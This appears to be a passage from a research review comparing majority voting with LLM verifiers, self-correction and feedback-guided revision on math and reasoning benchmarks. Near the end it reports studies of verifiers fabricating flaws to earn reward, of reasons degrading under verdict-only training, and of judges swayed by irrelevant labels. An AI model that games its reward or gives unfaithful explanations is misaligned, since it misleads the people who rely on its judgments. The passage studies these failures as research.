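Half of these problems were altered versions that GPT-OSS-120B had helped validate, but the gains were similar on the unaltered half. Token counts are a reasonable measure of compute here because GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token.

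Agrawal and colleagues did not test a larger vote. They consider it unlikely that eight samples would match the verifier, because the fourth sample added only 0.6 to 1.4 points. That is weak evidence, because going from an odd to an even number of votes adds little. When only two answers compete and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, three or four votes pick the right answer 64.8% of the time, but five do so 68.3% of the time. However, the extra tokens are enough for only one to three more samples, so voting would probably not have closed the gap, especially on JEEBench.

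The result depended on the strength of the verifier. In a related test with a more structured prompt, the small models checked their own solutions and scored 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than voting. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found a similar problem in workflow planning, where a verifier that could override the vote corrected 90 errors but overturned 175 correct decisions. A system can avoid some of these errors by testing whether a verdict is strong enough evidence to outweigh the votes.

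A strong verifier may also beat majority voting because it can solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, points out that a lead over voting does not by itself show whether the verifier is good at selecting solutions or just better at solving problems. Agrawal and colleagues did not test GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy when it answers the questions directly. If it did better alone, the small models' solutions would be unnecessary. This matters less for the Cerebras result with Qwen3-32B, because the verifier averages only 0.68 on AIME 2025 when it solves the problems itself.

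The outcome can also depend on which tokens are counted. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that either certifies an answer or gives none. The verifier used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem, while one solution from Qwen3-14B used 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. Matching output tokens gives voting 8 samples, but matching all tokens gives it 19. Singhi and colleagues' formula counts only output tokens, which favors verifiers with long inputs. Over three runs, 92 of the verifier's 105 certified answers (87.6%) were correct. A vote that required all eight samples to agree was correct on 29 of 35 (82.9%), a difference of fewer than two answers in 35.

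No single way of dividing a budget is always best. Iyengar compared one judge with a majority of nine. With 64 candidates per problem, the extra judges raised accuracy on GPQA by 4.8 points but made almost no difference on MATH-500, where most of the judges accepted many wrong answers. Iyengar's method estimates the best division from a small set of problems with known answers, and it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shifts checks among candidates and criteria as results come in.

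### Stronger models and easier benchmarks

Most of these comparisons use small models and tests that are easy for newer models. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that plain voting with GPT-OSS-20B already reaches 96.7% on AIME, which leaves only one of the exam's 30 problems for a better method to gain. Agrawal and colleagues chose small generators because the gap between voting and coverage on GSM8K was only 2.1 points with larger ones. In Shi and Jin's tests, Heimdall also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro less than it helped weaker models, although it raised Gemini's score on AIME 2025 to 93.0%.

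The ratios, such as 8 times the compute to match voting, are therefore unlikely to carry over to current models, because they depend on the length of the checks, the quality of the verifier and the point at which voting levels off. Whether a verifier beats voting should still depend on how much room for improvement voting leaves. In *Selecting or Solving?*, the result depended first on how close the vote was to its ceiling, and only then on the verifier's strength. The larger gains that Singhi and colleagues found on hard problems fit this pattern. A useful new test would therefore use problems that a strong generator sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

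Voting also requires answers that can be matched automatically. Two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same text, so counting identical answers does not work. For those tasks, the relevant comparison is between verifier selection and running tests, using a simpler scoring method, or making a single attempt with a stronger model.

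## When a verdict should overturn the majority

When a verifier scores another answer higher than the majority answer, whether to overturn the majority depends on how reliable the verdict is and how often majorities of that size are right.

### How strong the verdict must be

Agrawal and colleagues express this as a rule. The strength of a verdict is its likelihood ratio, Λ, which is the verifier's true-accept rate divided by its false-accept rate. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 8, and each acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 8. If it accepts everything, the ratio is 1 and its verdicts carry no information.

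Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. An accepted challenger should replace the majority answer if its new odds are higher than the majority's:

Λ × odds(challenger) > odds(majority)

Dividing both sides by the challenger's odds gives the required ratio:

Λ > odds(majority) / odds(challenger)

Agrawal and colleagues estimated that, on part of GSM8K with four samples per problem, answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three votes 77.8%. These rates correspond to odds of about 0.11, 1.04 and 3.5, so a verdict needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to overturn a 3–1 majority.

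The rule is stricter than necessary because it leaves the majority's odds unchanged after the verdict. Two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the majority. Suppose the system overturns a 3–1 majority whenever the verifier accepts the challenger, with true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f. Rescues then make up 0.097t of cases, and regressions make up 0.778f. Rescues outnumber regressions when t/f is above the exact threshold of 0.778/0.097, or about 8.

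| Vote | Ratio required by the rule | Ratio at which rescues equal regressions |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 32.4 | 8.0 |
| 2–1–1 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 2–2 | 1 | 1 |

The thresholds are approximate because the 9.7% is an average over all single-vote answers, not only those facing a 3–1 majority. The stricter rule can still make sense when a regression does more harm than a missed rescue. At a ratio of 32, overturning a 3–1 majority produces about four rescues for every regression.

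In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a 2–1 split on 686 questions, with the majority right on 511 and the minority right on 175. Overturning one of these majorities therefore improves expected accuracy only if the verdict's likelihood ratio in favor of the minority is above 511/175, or about 2.9.

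When GPT-4o read the debates and chose a winner, it produced 70 rescues and 94 regressions, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. It accepted 40% of the right minority answers and 18% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 2.2. A small classifier, trained on features such as who changed position and who introduced new arguments, had a ratio of about 13. It produced 39 rescues and only 9 regressions, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. That gain is somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold for each dataset on the same predictions they scored. With one threshold for all datasets, the best gain was 1.1 points.

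### Changing only the verifier

Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the verifier matters by changing the verifier model while keeping the candidates, prompt and decision rule the same. The candidates were the small models' four samples per problem from the previous section. When the samples disagreed, the verifier had to quote the facts each solution relied on, check the conditions the solution needed, and call it sound or flawed, all without seeing the vote counts. The system returned the sound answer with the most votes, or the majority answer if no solution passed.

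Each small model checked its own candidates in one version, while GPT-OSS-120B checked all the candidates in the other. JEEBench consists of questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Self-check | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Rescues / regressions | 18 / 57 | 28 / 50 | 33 / 50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as verifier | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
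| Rescues / regressions | 61 / 2 | 59 / 1 | 28 / 1 |

Self-checking lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points, although the loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. The independent verifier raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points.

The likelihood ratios explain the difference. A small model's verdict that its own solution was sound had a ratio of 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. These ratios are high enough to break a tie but too low to overturn any majority in the table of thresholds. Even with a second verdict that the majority's solution was flawed, the combined ratio was at most 2.3 on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH-500. GPT-OSS-120B had ratios of 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

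The small models often cited the right evidence but misapplied it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

A high likelihood ratio makes overturns worthwhile, but the true-accept rate determines how many occur. GPT-OSS-120B had its highest ratio on JEEBench, but its gain there was its smallest because it accepted only 25% of correct candidates. It rescued 28 of the 138 cases in which the majority was wrong and another candidate was right. On GSM8K, it accepted 87% of correct candidates and rescued 61 of 71 such cases. The demanding prompt was partly responsible for the low acceptance rate on JEEBench, since the same model rescued 98 of the JEEBench cases when it could judge more freely.

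Most of the 169 overturns did not require very strong evidence, because 142 of them came in ties or in votes split among three or four answers. The verifier overturned a 3–1 majority 14 times on GSM8K, with 10 rescues and 2 regressions, and 5 times on MATH-500, all rescues. Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated the rule's 3–1 threshold for each benchmark, and the verifier fell short both times, with 47.5 against a threshold of 51.9 on GSM8K and 11.8 against 27.9 on MATH-500. The good results are consistent with a lower real threshold, but 19 cases are too few to confirm this.

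On the unaltered half of the problems, which GPT-OSS-120B had not helped validate, the gains were 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

The experiment also lacks the two controls from the previous section: a vote over more samples using the same compute, and GPT-OSS-120B solving the problems by itself.

Ma and Zhang (2026) come close to supplying that second control in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* They took a 16-sample vote from one model on 150 competition math problems, then replaced the winning answer if enough of eight responses from another model agreed on a different one. When the second model was more accurate and five of its eight responses had to agree, this produced 9 rescues per 100 cases and fewer regressions.

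However, Ma and Zhang's weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did not help. Combining its vote with responses from either of their two stronger models took 16 extra samples and was less accurate than a vote among the stronger model's eight responses alone, whatever level of agreement they required. This does not fully answer the question about GPT-OSS-120B, because the stronger models solved each problem eight times, whereas a verifier writes only one judgment and so might still use less compute.

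### Strength and independence

GPT-OSS-120B differs from the small generators in size, model family and training for reasoning, so Agrawal and colleagues cannot tell which difference made it a better verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, and their results suggest that a verifier's independence from the generator matters as well as its strength. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from a different model family.

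Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from related models, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when the generator's solutions resembled their own. This is a correlation across pairs of models, but it fits the idea that a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it would make itself.

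Another possible reason is that some models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check may add little for Qwen3 because the model already missed the remaining errors when it checked its work the first time.

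These gains are measured against a single attempt, which is much easier to beat than a vote. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5. A self-check with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises the odds to 2.4, so 71% of the accepted solutions are correct. The same check would lower accuracy if it overturned 3–1 majorities. A developer who tested it only against single attempts would therefore overestimate its value.

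A model can also get more independent evidence by using a different method. Ma and Zhang had the original model generate eight more solutions, either by ordinary reasoning or by writing and running programs. When six of the eight had to agree before the answer changed, the programs produced 2.6 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions. Ordinary reasoning rarely changed the answer, and never did when seven or eight had to agree. The programs may have helped because running them avoids arithmetic mistakes, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

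Restricting a weak verifier to close votes can prevent most of the harm it does, but may gain little accuracy. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, GPT-4o overturned many correct decisions about workflows. Allowing it to intervene only when the top two answers had similar support removed most of that harm. But even the best cutoff, chosen after the results were known, gained only four cases across nine sets of 183 tasks. When the majority was wrong and the right workflow was among the top three, GPT-4o had chosen correctly in 90 of 181 cases, compared with 66 expected by chance. Overturning the majority takes less evidence when the vote is close, but the verdict still has to provide that evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would judge.

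### What changes the two rates

A verifier's likelihood ratio depends on the problems and on the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, judge one another's solutions and their own on 12 benchmarks covering math, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

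Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions as problems became easier, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Their written judgments suggest that they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own attempt.

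The generator's strength mainly affected whether verifiers detected errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that each generator sometimes got wrong, so the gap is not simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic mistakes, while stronger models more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

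These rejection rates limit the likelihood ratio. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama's wrong solutions, so even if it accepted every correct one, its ratio would be only 1/0.32, or 3.1. It accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, which lowers the maximum to 1/0.83, or 1.2. The same verifier could therefore provide useful evidence about a weak generator's solutions but almost none about a strong one's.

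Verification can narrow the accuracy gap between generators. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

A stronger verifier helped most consistently on problems of medium difficulty. On math problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a verifier's ability to solve problems had a correlation above 0.9 with its ability to judge solutions. On hard problems, stronger solvers were hardly better judges. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged solutions about equally well. On very easy problems, even weak verifiers recognized most correct solutions. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier therefore made little difference on very easy or hard problems, or when the generator was strong.

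Most of these verifiers did not use long reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their reasoning mode. Both were better at rejecting wrong solutions on easier problems, but they were still worse at detecting a strong generator's errors than a weak one's.

### Can training substitute for size?

The Cerebras result with Qwen3-32B seems to conflict with these findings. Garg and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter verifier from the same family, and the other studies found verification least useful when the generator is strong and the verifier is related to it.

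Part of the explanation is that the Cerebras retry rule breaks ties rather than overturning majorities. It starts with two candidates, so a disagreement is a 1–1 tie, and any likelihood ratio above 1 helps choose between them. The result shows that a small verifier can break ties and decide when to stop, which is easier than correcting a 16-sample vote.

The verifier's ratings can be used to estimate roughly when it could overturn a majority. If half the candidates in its training data were correct, a calibrated rating of 8 (a 74% chance of being correct) corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.8. A rating of 10 means at least a 90% chance, so the ratio is at least 9. On the GSM8K figures, a 10 for the challenger would be just enough to overturn a 3–1 majority, but an 8 would not be enough to overturn even a 2–1–1 vote. A low rating for the majority answer would add evidence, but less than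 an independent verdict would, because both ratings come from the same judgment.

This calculation assumes that the ratings remain calibrated for Qwen3-32B's solutions. The verifier trained only on solutions from Qwen3-8B, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it could accept incorrect solutions more often when they come from a stronger model. Garg and colleagues do not report the verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates for Qwen3-32B.

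Training can make a verifier's verdicts more informative without making the model larger. Before training, Qwen3-8B strongly tended to give every solution a high score, so a high score from it was weak evidence. If Heimdall was equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, its gain in accuracy on AIME 2024 raised its likelihood ratio from 1.7 to 17. The classifier from He et al. is smaller still, and its verdicts were more informative than GPT-4o's.

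A stricter test is whether a trained verifier can correct a generator of its own size. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* used a trained copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter generator as the verifier. The results below cover problems whose 32 solutions included at least one right and one wrong, split by whether correct solutions were a minority or a majority.

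| | Problems | Verifier's choice correct | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |

Voting sometimes succeeds even when most solutions are wrong, because the wrong ones can be split among many answers. On Countdown, the verifier corrected most of the vote's mistakes and did no worse than voting when the vote was already reliable. On GSM8K, its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It chose correctly on about 27 more problems than voting when correct solutions were in the minority, but on about 23 fewer when they were in the majority.

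Training therefore made up for the lack of a larger verifier on Countdown but only partly on GSM8K. This may be because a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number.

The verifier in this experiment also chose the solution with the highest score regardless of the vote. A system cannot determine in advance whether correct solutions are in the minority, but it can measure how lopsided the vote is. Requiring stronger evidence to overturn a larger majority might have kept many of the 27 gains while avoiding some of the 23 losses.

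The harder test for the Cerebras verifier would be problems that Qwen3-32B can solve but the verifier cannot. AIME 2025 has few clear examples because the verifier can solve most of that exam itself. If the verifier checks solutions by working out its own answer, as many of Zhou and colleagues' verifiers did, it would tend to reject correct solutions to problems it cannot solve. Its true-accept rate on those problems would show how far training can substitute for model size.

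## What the written reasons add

The rules for overturning a majority use only the verifier's verdict or rating. An explanatory verifier also writes reasons, which could be useful in three ways. Reasoning before rating may make the rating more accurate, a model revising the answer can use the reasons as feedback, and a person can read them to decide whether to trust the rating. Each use needs its own evidence, because reasoning can improve a rating without being a sound explanation, and a model may not use sound criticism when it revises an answer.

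### Reasoning before the rating

Zhang and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 by training Google's Gemma models as discriminative verifiers, as verifiers that reason in writing, and as direct verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. The direct verifiers did about as well as the discriminative ones or slightly better, while the reasoning verifiers did substantially better than the direct ones. The improvement therefore came mainly from the written reasoning, not from expressing the score as a word.

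They also trained verifiers only on grade-school problems and used them to choose solutions in other areas of math.

| Subject | Single attempt | Discriminative verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school math | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College math | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having a verifier at all. In abstract algebra, the discriminative verifier added 12.1 points, and reasoning added another 3.5.

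Even the 3.5 points may not come from reasoning alone. The reasoning verifier averaged 32 checks of each solution, although on college math a single check beat the discriminative verifier. It also trained on richer data, example checks that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote with access to a reference solution. Training on checks written without one produced a worse verifier.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the reasons matters. They used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models to choose the better of two responses. One version of each model was rewarded only for the right choice. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched those of human experts. With the combined reward, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 82.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 84.6% for the 30-billion-parameter model,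 compared with 76.8% and 80.3% when only the choice was rewarded.

Both versions wrote reasons, so the difference comes from rewarding the content of those reasons. But the human reasons also gave the model information that a right-or-wrong label lacks. On the math portions of the benchmarks, only the smaller model improved. The larger model scored 95.5% instead of 95.9% on one benchmark and 82.1% either way on the other.

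Repeatedly sampling long critiques also makes the strongest judges a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes.

### Free-form judgment against a checklist

Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B judged candidates more accurately in free form than with the checklist in their structured prompt, which they had expected to improve its verdicts. The free-form judge, a control run on the same candidates, was more accurate by 0.6 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MATH-500 and 9.2 on JEEBench. It also used fewer tokens, adding 21% to 69% to the number used for sampling, compared with 44% to 100% for the checklist.

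The checklist lost mainly because the judge often approved no candidate, which left the majority answer in place. Among problems where the samples disagreed, the judge approved none 24% of the time on GSM8K, 63% on MATH-500 and 88% on JEEBench. When it approved exactly one candidate, the two methods differed in only 2 of 231 cases on GSM8K and none of 187 on MATH-500.

Agrawal and colleagues tried a more lenient rule that accepted candidates the judge called sound despite one failed item, but such candidates were so rare that the results did not change. They could not establish why the judge approved so few solutions to hard problems.

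On MATH-500, the checklist replaced only one correct majority answer with a wrong one, compared with five for the free-form judge. It also gave some information about the cause of an error. Some of the altered problems had a known trap answer, which a solver gets by applying the original problem's method unchanged. On GSM8K, the checklist judge attributed 75.6% of trap answers and 55.7% of other wrong answers to a mismatch with the given facts. The difference was not statistically significant on MATH-500 and was absent on JEEBench.

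The GSM8K result is the least certain, because it rests on seven of 1,170 cases. The experiment also compares two forms of reasoning, so it does not show how the judge would perform without written reasoning.

### The Cerebras revision experiment

Garg and colleagues also used the verifier's text as feedback. Qwen3-8B wrote two candidate solutions, the verifier judged them, and a model used the verifier's reasoning to write a final answer. For comparison, a model instead used what they call a simple consistency check. The table gives accuracy without and with the verifier for each model that wrote the final answer.

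| Test | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.49 → 0.49 | not reported |

With 30 problems a year, one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain, GPT-OSS-20B's 6 points on AIME 2025, is about two problems. Its gain on AIME 2024 is about one problem, and every other AIME change is smaller. Some figures must be averages over several runs, since a score of 0.65 would mean solving 19.5 of 30 problems, but Garg and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread. On LiveCodeBench, the verifier raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points but did not improve GPT-OSS-20B's.

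With feedback, Qwen3-8B scored at most two points above its single-attempt average on AIME, and the verifier did at least as well when it solved the problems itself. If the verifier works out an answer while judging, the final model could copy it.

GPT-OSS-20B needs to be compared with its own score when it ignores the candidates, which Garg and colleagues do not report. In the test described earlier, it reached 96.7% on AIME by voting over its own attempts. The settings may differ, but its 0.65 here suggests that it mostly chose between Qwen3-8B's two answers instead of solving the problem again.

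### Separating the text from the ratings

The experiment has no condition that separates the verifier's text from its ratings. A model that saw only ratings of 2 and 9 could still return the second, higher-rated candidate. A better test would keep the candidates, final model and length limit the same, and change only what the final model sees.

| Information given to the final model | What the condition measures |
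|---|---|
| Candidates only | The value of another attempt |
| Candidates and ratings | The value of knowing which candidate looks better |
| Candidates and reasons, with ratings, verdicts and final answers removed | The value of the criticism alone |
| Candidates, ratings and reasons | The value of combining them |

The test should also include a rule that returns the higher-rated candidate without revision, because revision wastes computation if it cannot beat that rule. Thirty problems would be too few. If two conditions gave different results on one problem in ten, it would take about 450 problems for a difference of 3 percentage points to reach twice its standard error.

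Researchers have designed similar controls for other tasks. *DeFAb* (2026), on scientific discovery, describes a planned experiment in which two groups of models get one revision each, but only one group sees feedback. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces detailed criticism with a generic message that the solution contains errors.

*CriticGEC* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for Chinese grammar correction. Detailed criticism raised a Qwen3 model's F0.5 score from 19.03 to 46.44 out of 100. F0.5 counts wrong corrections more heavily than missed ones. When told only that its answer was wrong, the model found slightly more errors but also made many more bad corrections. Criticism from an untrained Qwen3-8B lowered performance. The text of the criticism clearly mattered, but a grammar critic can often state the correction itself,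 while a math verifier may detect an error without knowing how to fix it.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for math. The researchers gave three Llama models up to ten chances to correct wrong answers, either telling them only that the answer was wrong or giving them detailed feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. On AIME 2024, final accuracy was 26.7 to 33.3 percentage points higher with the detailed feedback, or eight to ten more problems. However, GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer and a full solution, and a filter removed the final answer from its feedback but left intermediate steps. The result therefore shows how much informed feedback can add, but doesn't establish how much to expect from a verifier without the answer key.

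### Correcting an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can correct their own errors, which might make a separate verifier unnecessary. They asked models to review their answers, write feedback and try again. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process at a correct answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

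The answer key helped because it prevented the model from changing correct answers. A calibrated rating could partly replace it by showing which answers are worth revising. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another. After nine responses, the debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses.

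Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and found that a second pass usually improved on the first answer. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

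On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Across types of reasoning questions, the average gain correlated at 0.65 with how easy the answers were to check, as rated by two other language models. The numerical answer to a competition math problem is usually harder to check than a proposed solution to a logical formula, so math should benefit less.

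These results contradict the general claim in Huang and colleagues' title, but not their point about computation, because Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer with a single attempt rather than with a vote that used the same computation.

### When accurate feedback does not help

Accurate criticism helps only if the model acts on it. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then more slowly. On AIME, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they could have reached by following all the good feedback. Another language model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the subject, to Claude not properly using clear and accurate feedback.

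Neither the models' confidence nor their likely familiarity with the topic explained the failures. Making the models avoid answers they had already tried improved accuracy, which suggests that some kept repeating their earlier mistakes. However, that method relied on knowing that every earlier answer was wrong. With a fallible verifier, it would sometimes rule out the right answer.

The problem is much smaller for the strongest current models, at least when the feedback is exact. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text under constraints such as an exact word count. A program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the constraints 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3-32B and 38.1% for Qwen3-8B.

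Part of the gap could reflect better first drafts, so in another test several small models revised identical ones. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was still 42.5 to 77.1 points higher than the others'. The ability to use feedback therefore varies greatly even among models of similar size. This may help explain why GPT-OSS-20B gained more than Qwen3-8B from the Cerebras verifier on AIME, although the order was reversed on code.

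A system can also use confidence to decide whether to revise at all. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) trained a small controller that estimates the chance of success for three choices: return the latest draft, return a safer fallback answer, or run another round of criticism and revision. The results below are for general reasoning problems, with the computation needed to always run all four rounds set to 1.

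| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 60.3% | 0.240 |
| Best fixed number of rounds | 68.1% | 0.632 |
| All four rounds | 68.8% | 1.000 |
| Controller, uncalibrated | 66.7% | 0.606 |
| Controller, calibrated | 68.0% | 0.579 |
| Controller, calibrated and cautious when uncertain | 68.4% | 0.529 |

The full controller mainly saves compute. It used 16% less than the best fixed number of rounds and was only 0.3 points more accurate. Calibration improved accuracy and reduced compute, which supports using a verifier's rating to decide when to revise. In repeated runs against another adaptive method, the controller always used less compute, but its overall advantage after accounting for accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

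### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Readers need the verifier's reasons to be accurate, so the errors they describe must be real. The reasons should also be faithful, which means they describe what decided the rating. Suppose the verifier correctly rejects the solution to Tim's cable problem that ends in $42. If it writes that the Netflix price is wrong, the reason is inaccurate. If it writes that the solution missed the word "each", the reason is accurate, but it is unfaithful if the verifier gave the low rating only because it had calculated a different answer.

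Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing models' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the right response. The larger model, o3, found that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised its choice for using emoji and for a heading that claimed to respect the limit, but didn't check the length. Across the benchmark, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less.

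Training that rewards only the verdict can make the reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way, the average share of expert reasons it reproduced fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of all reasons. When the training also rewarded the reasons, the share of expert reasons reproduced rose to 37.2%, and praise without comparison almost disappeared. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

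This result raises a concern about the Cerebras verifier, whose reward also ignores the written reasons. The evidence is indirect because these tasks involved human preferences, and because valid reasons earned no credit if the experts had not mentioned them. In math, superficial clues may not replace careful checking as easily.

Faithfulness requires a different test, because even a true reason may have had no effect on the rating. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare pairs of summaries and changed only irrelevant labels, such as whether each summary was attributed to a language model or an older program. The labels substantially affected the models' choices and explanations. Asking the models for evidence on each criterion first, and forbidding later changes to it, reduced the effect.

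A similar experiment could test the Cerebras verifier by changing only the last line of the faulty solution to Tim's problem, from $42 to $34. If the rating rises sharply, the original rating was due to the final answer, even if the written reasons gave the price of the bundle as the error. The verifier's training encourages it to rate solutions by their final answers, because its math labels depend only on the final number.

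### Training a model to check the reasons

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for written proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. The verifier lists the problems it finds and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on the format and on how close the score was to a human expert's. The researchers recognized that a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and making up the problems it listed.

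To discourage invented flaws, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws reported by the verifier exist and justify its score. The training data was a set of the verifier's analyses that experts had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented flaws received little reward. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. Because the same model provided both the training signal and the measurement, part of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to produce what the meta-verifier grades highly.

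Written descriptions of flaws also helped label new training data. The system generated several analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the reported flaws several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws in any analysis, the proof received a 1. This works because checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

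The finished model, DeepSeekMath-V2, uses the analyses to revise its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that report flaws, and writes a new proof from each pair. It repeats this process until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 times. With this method, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

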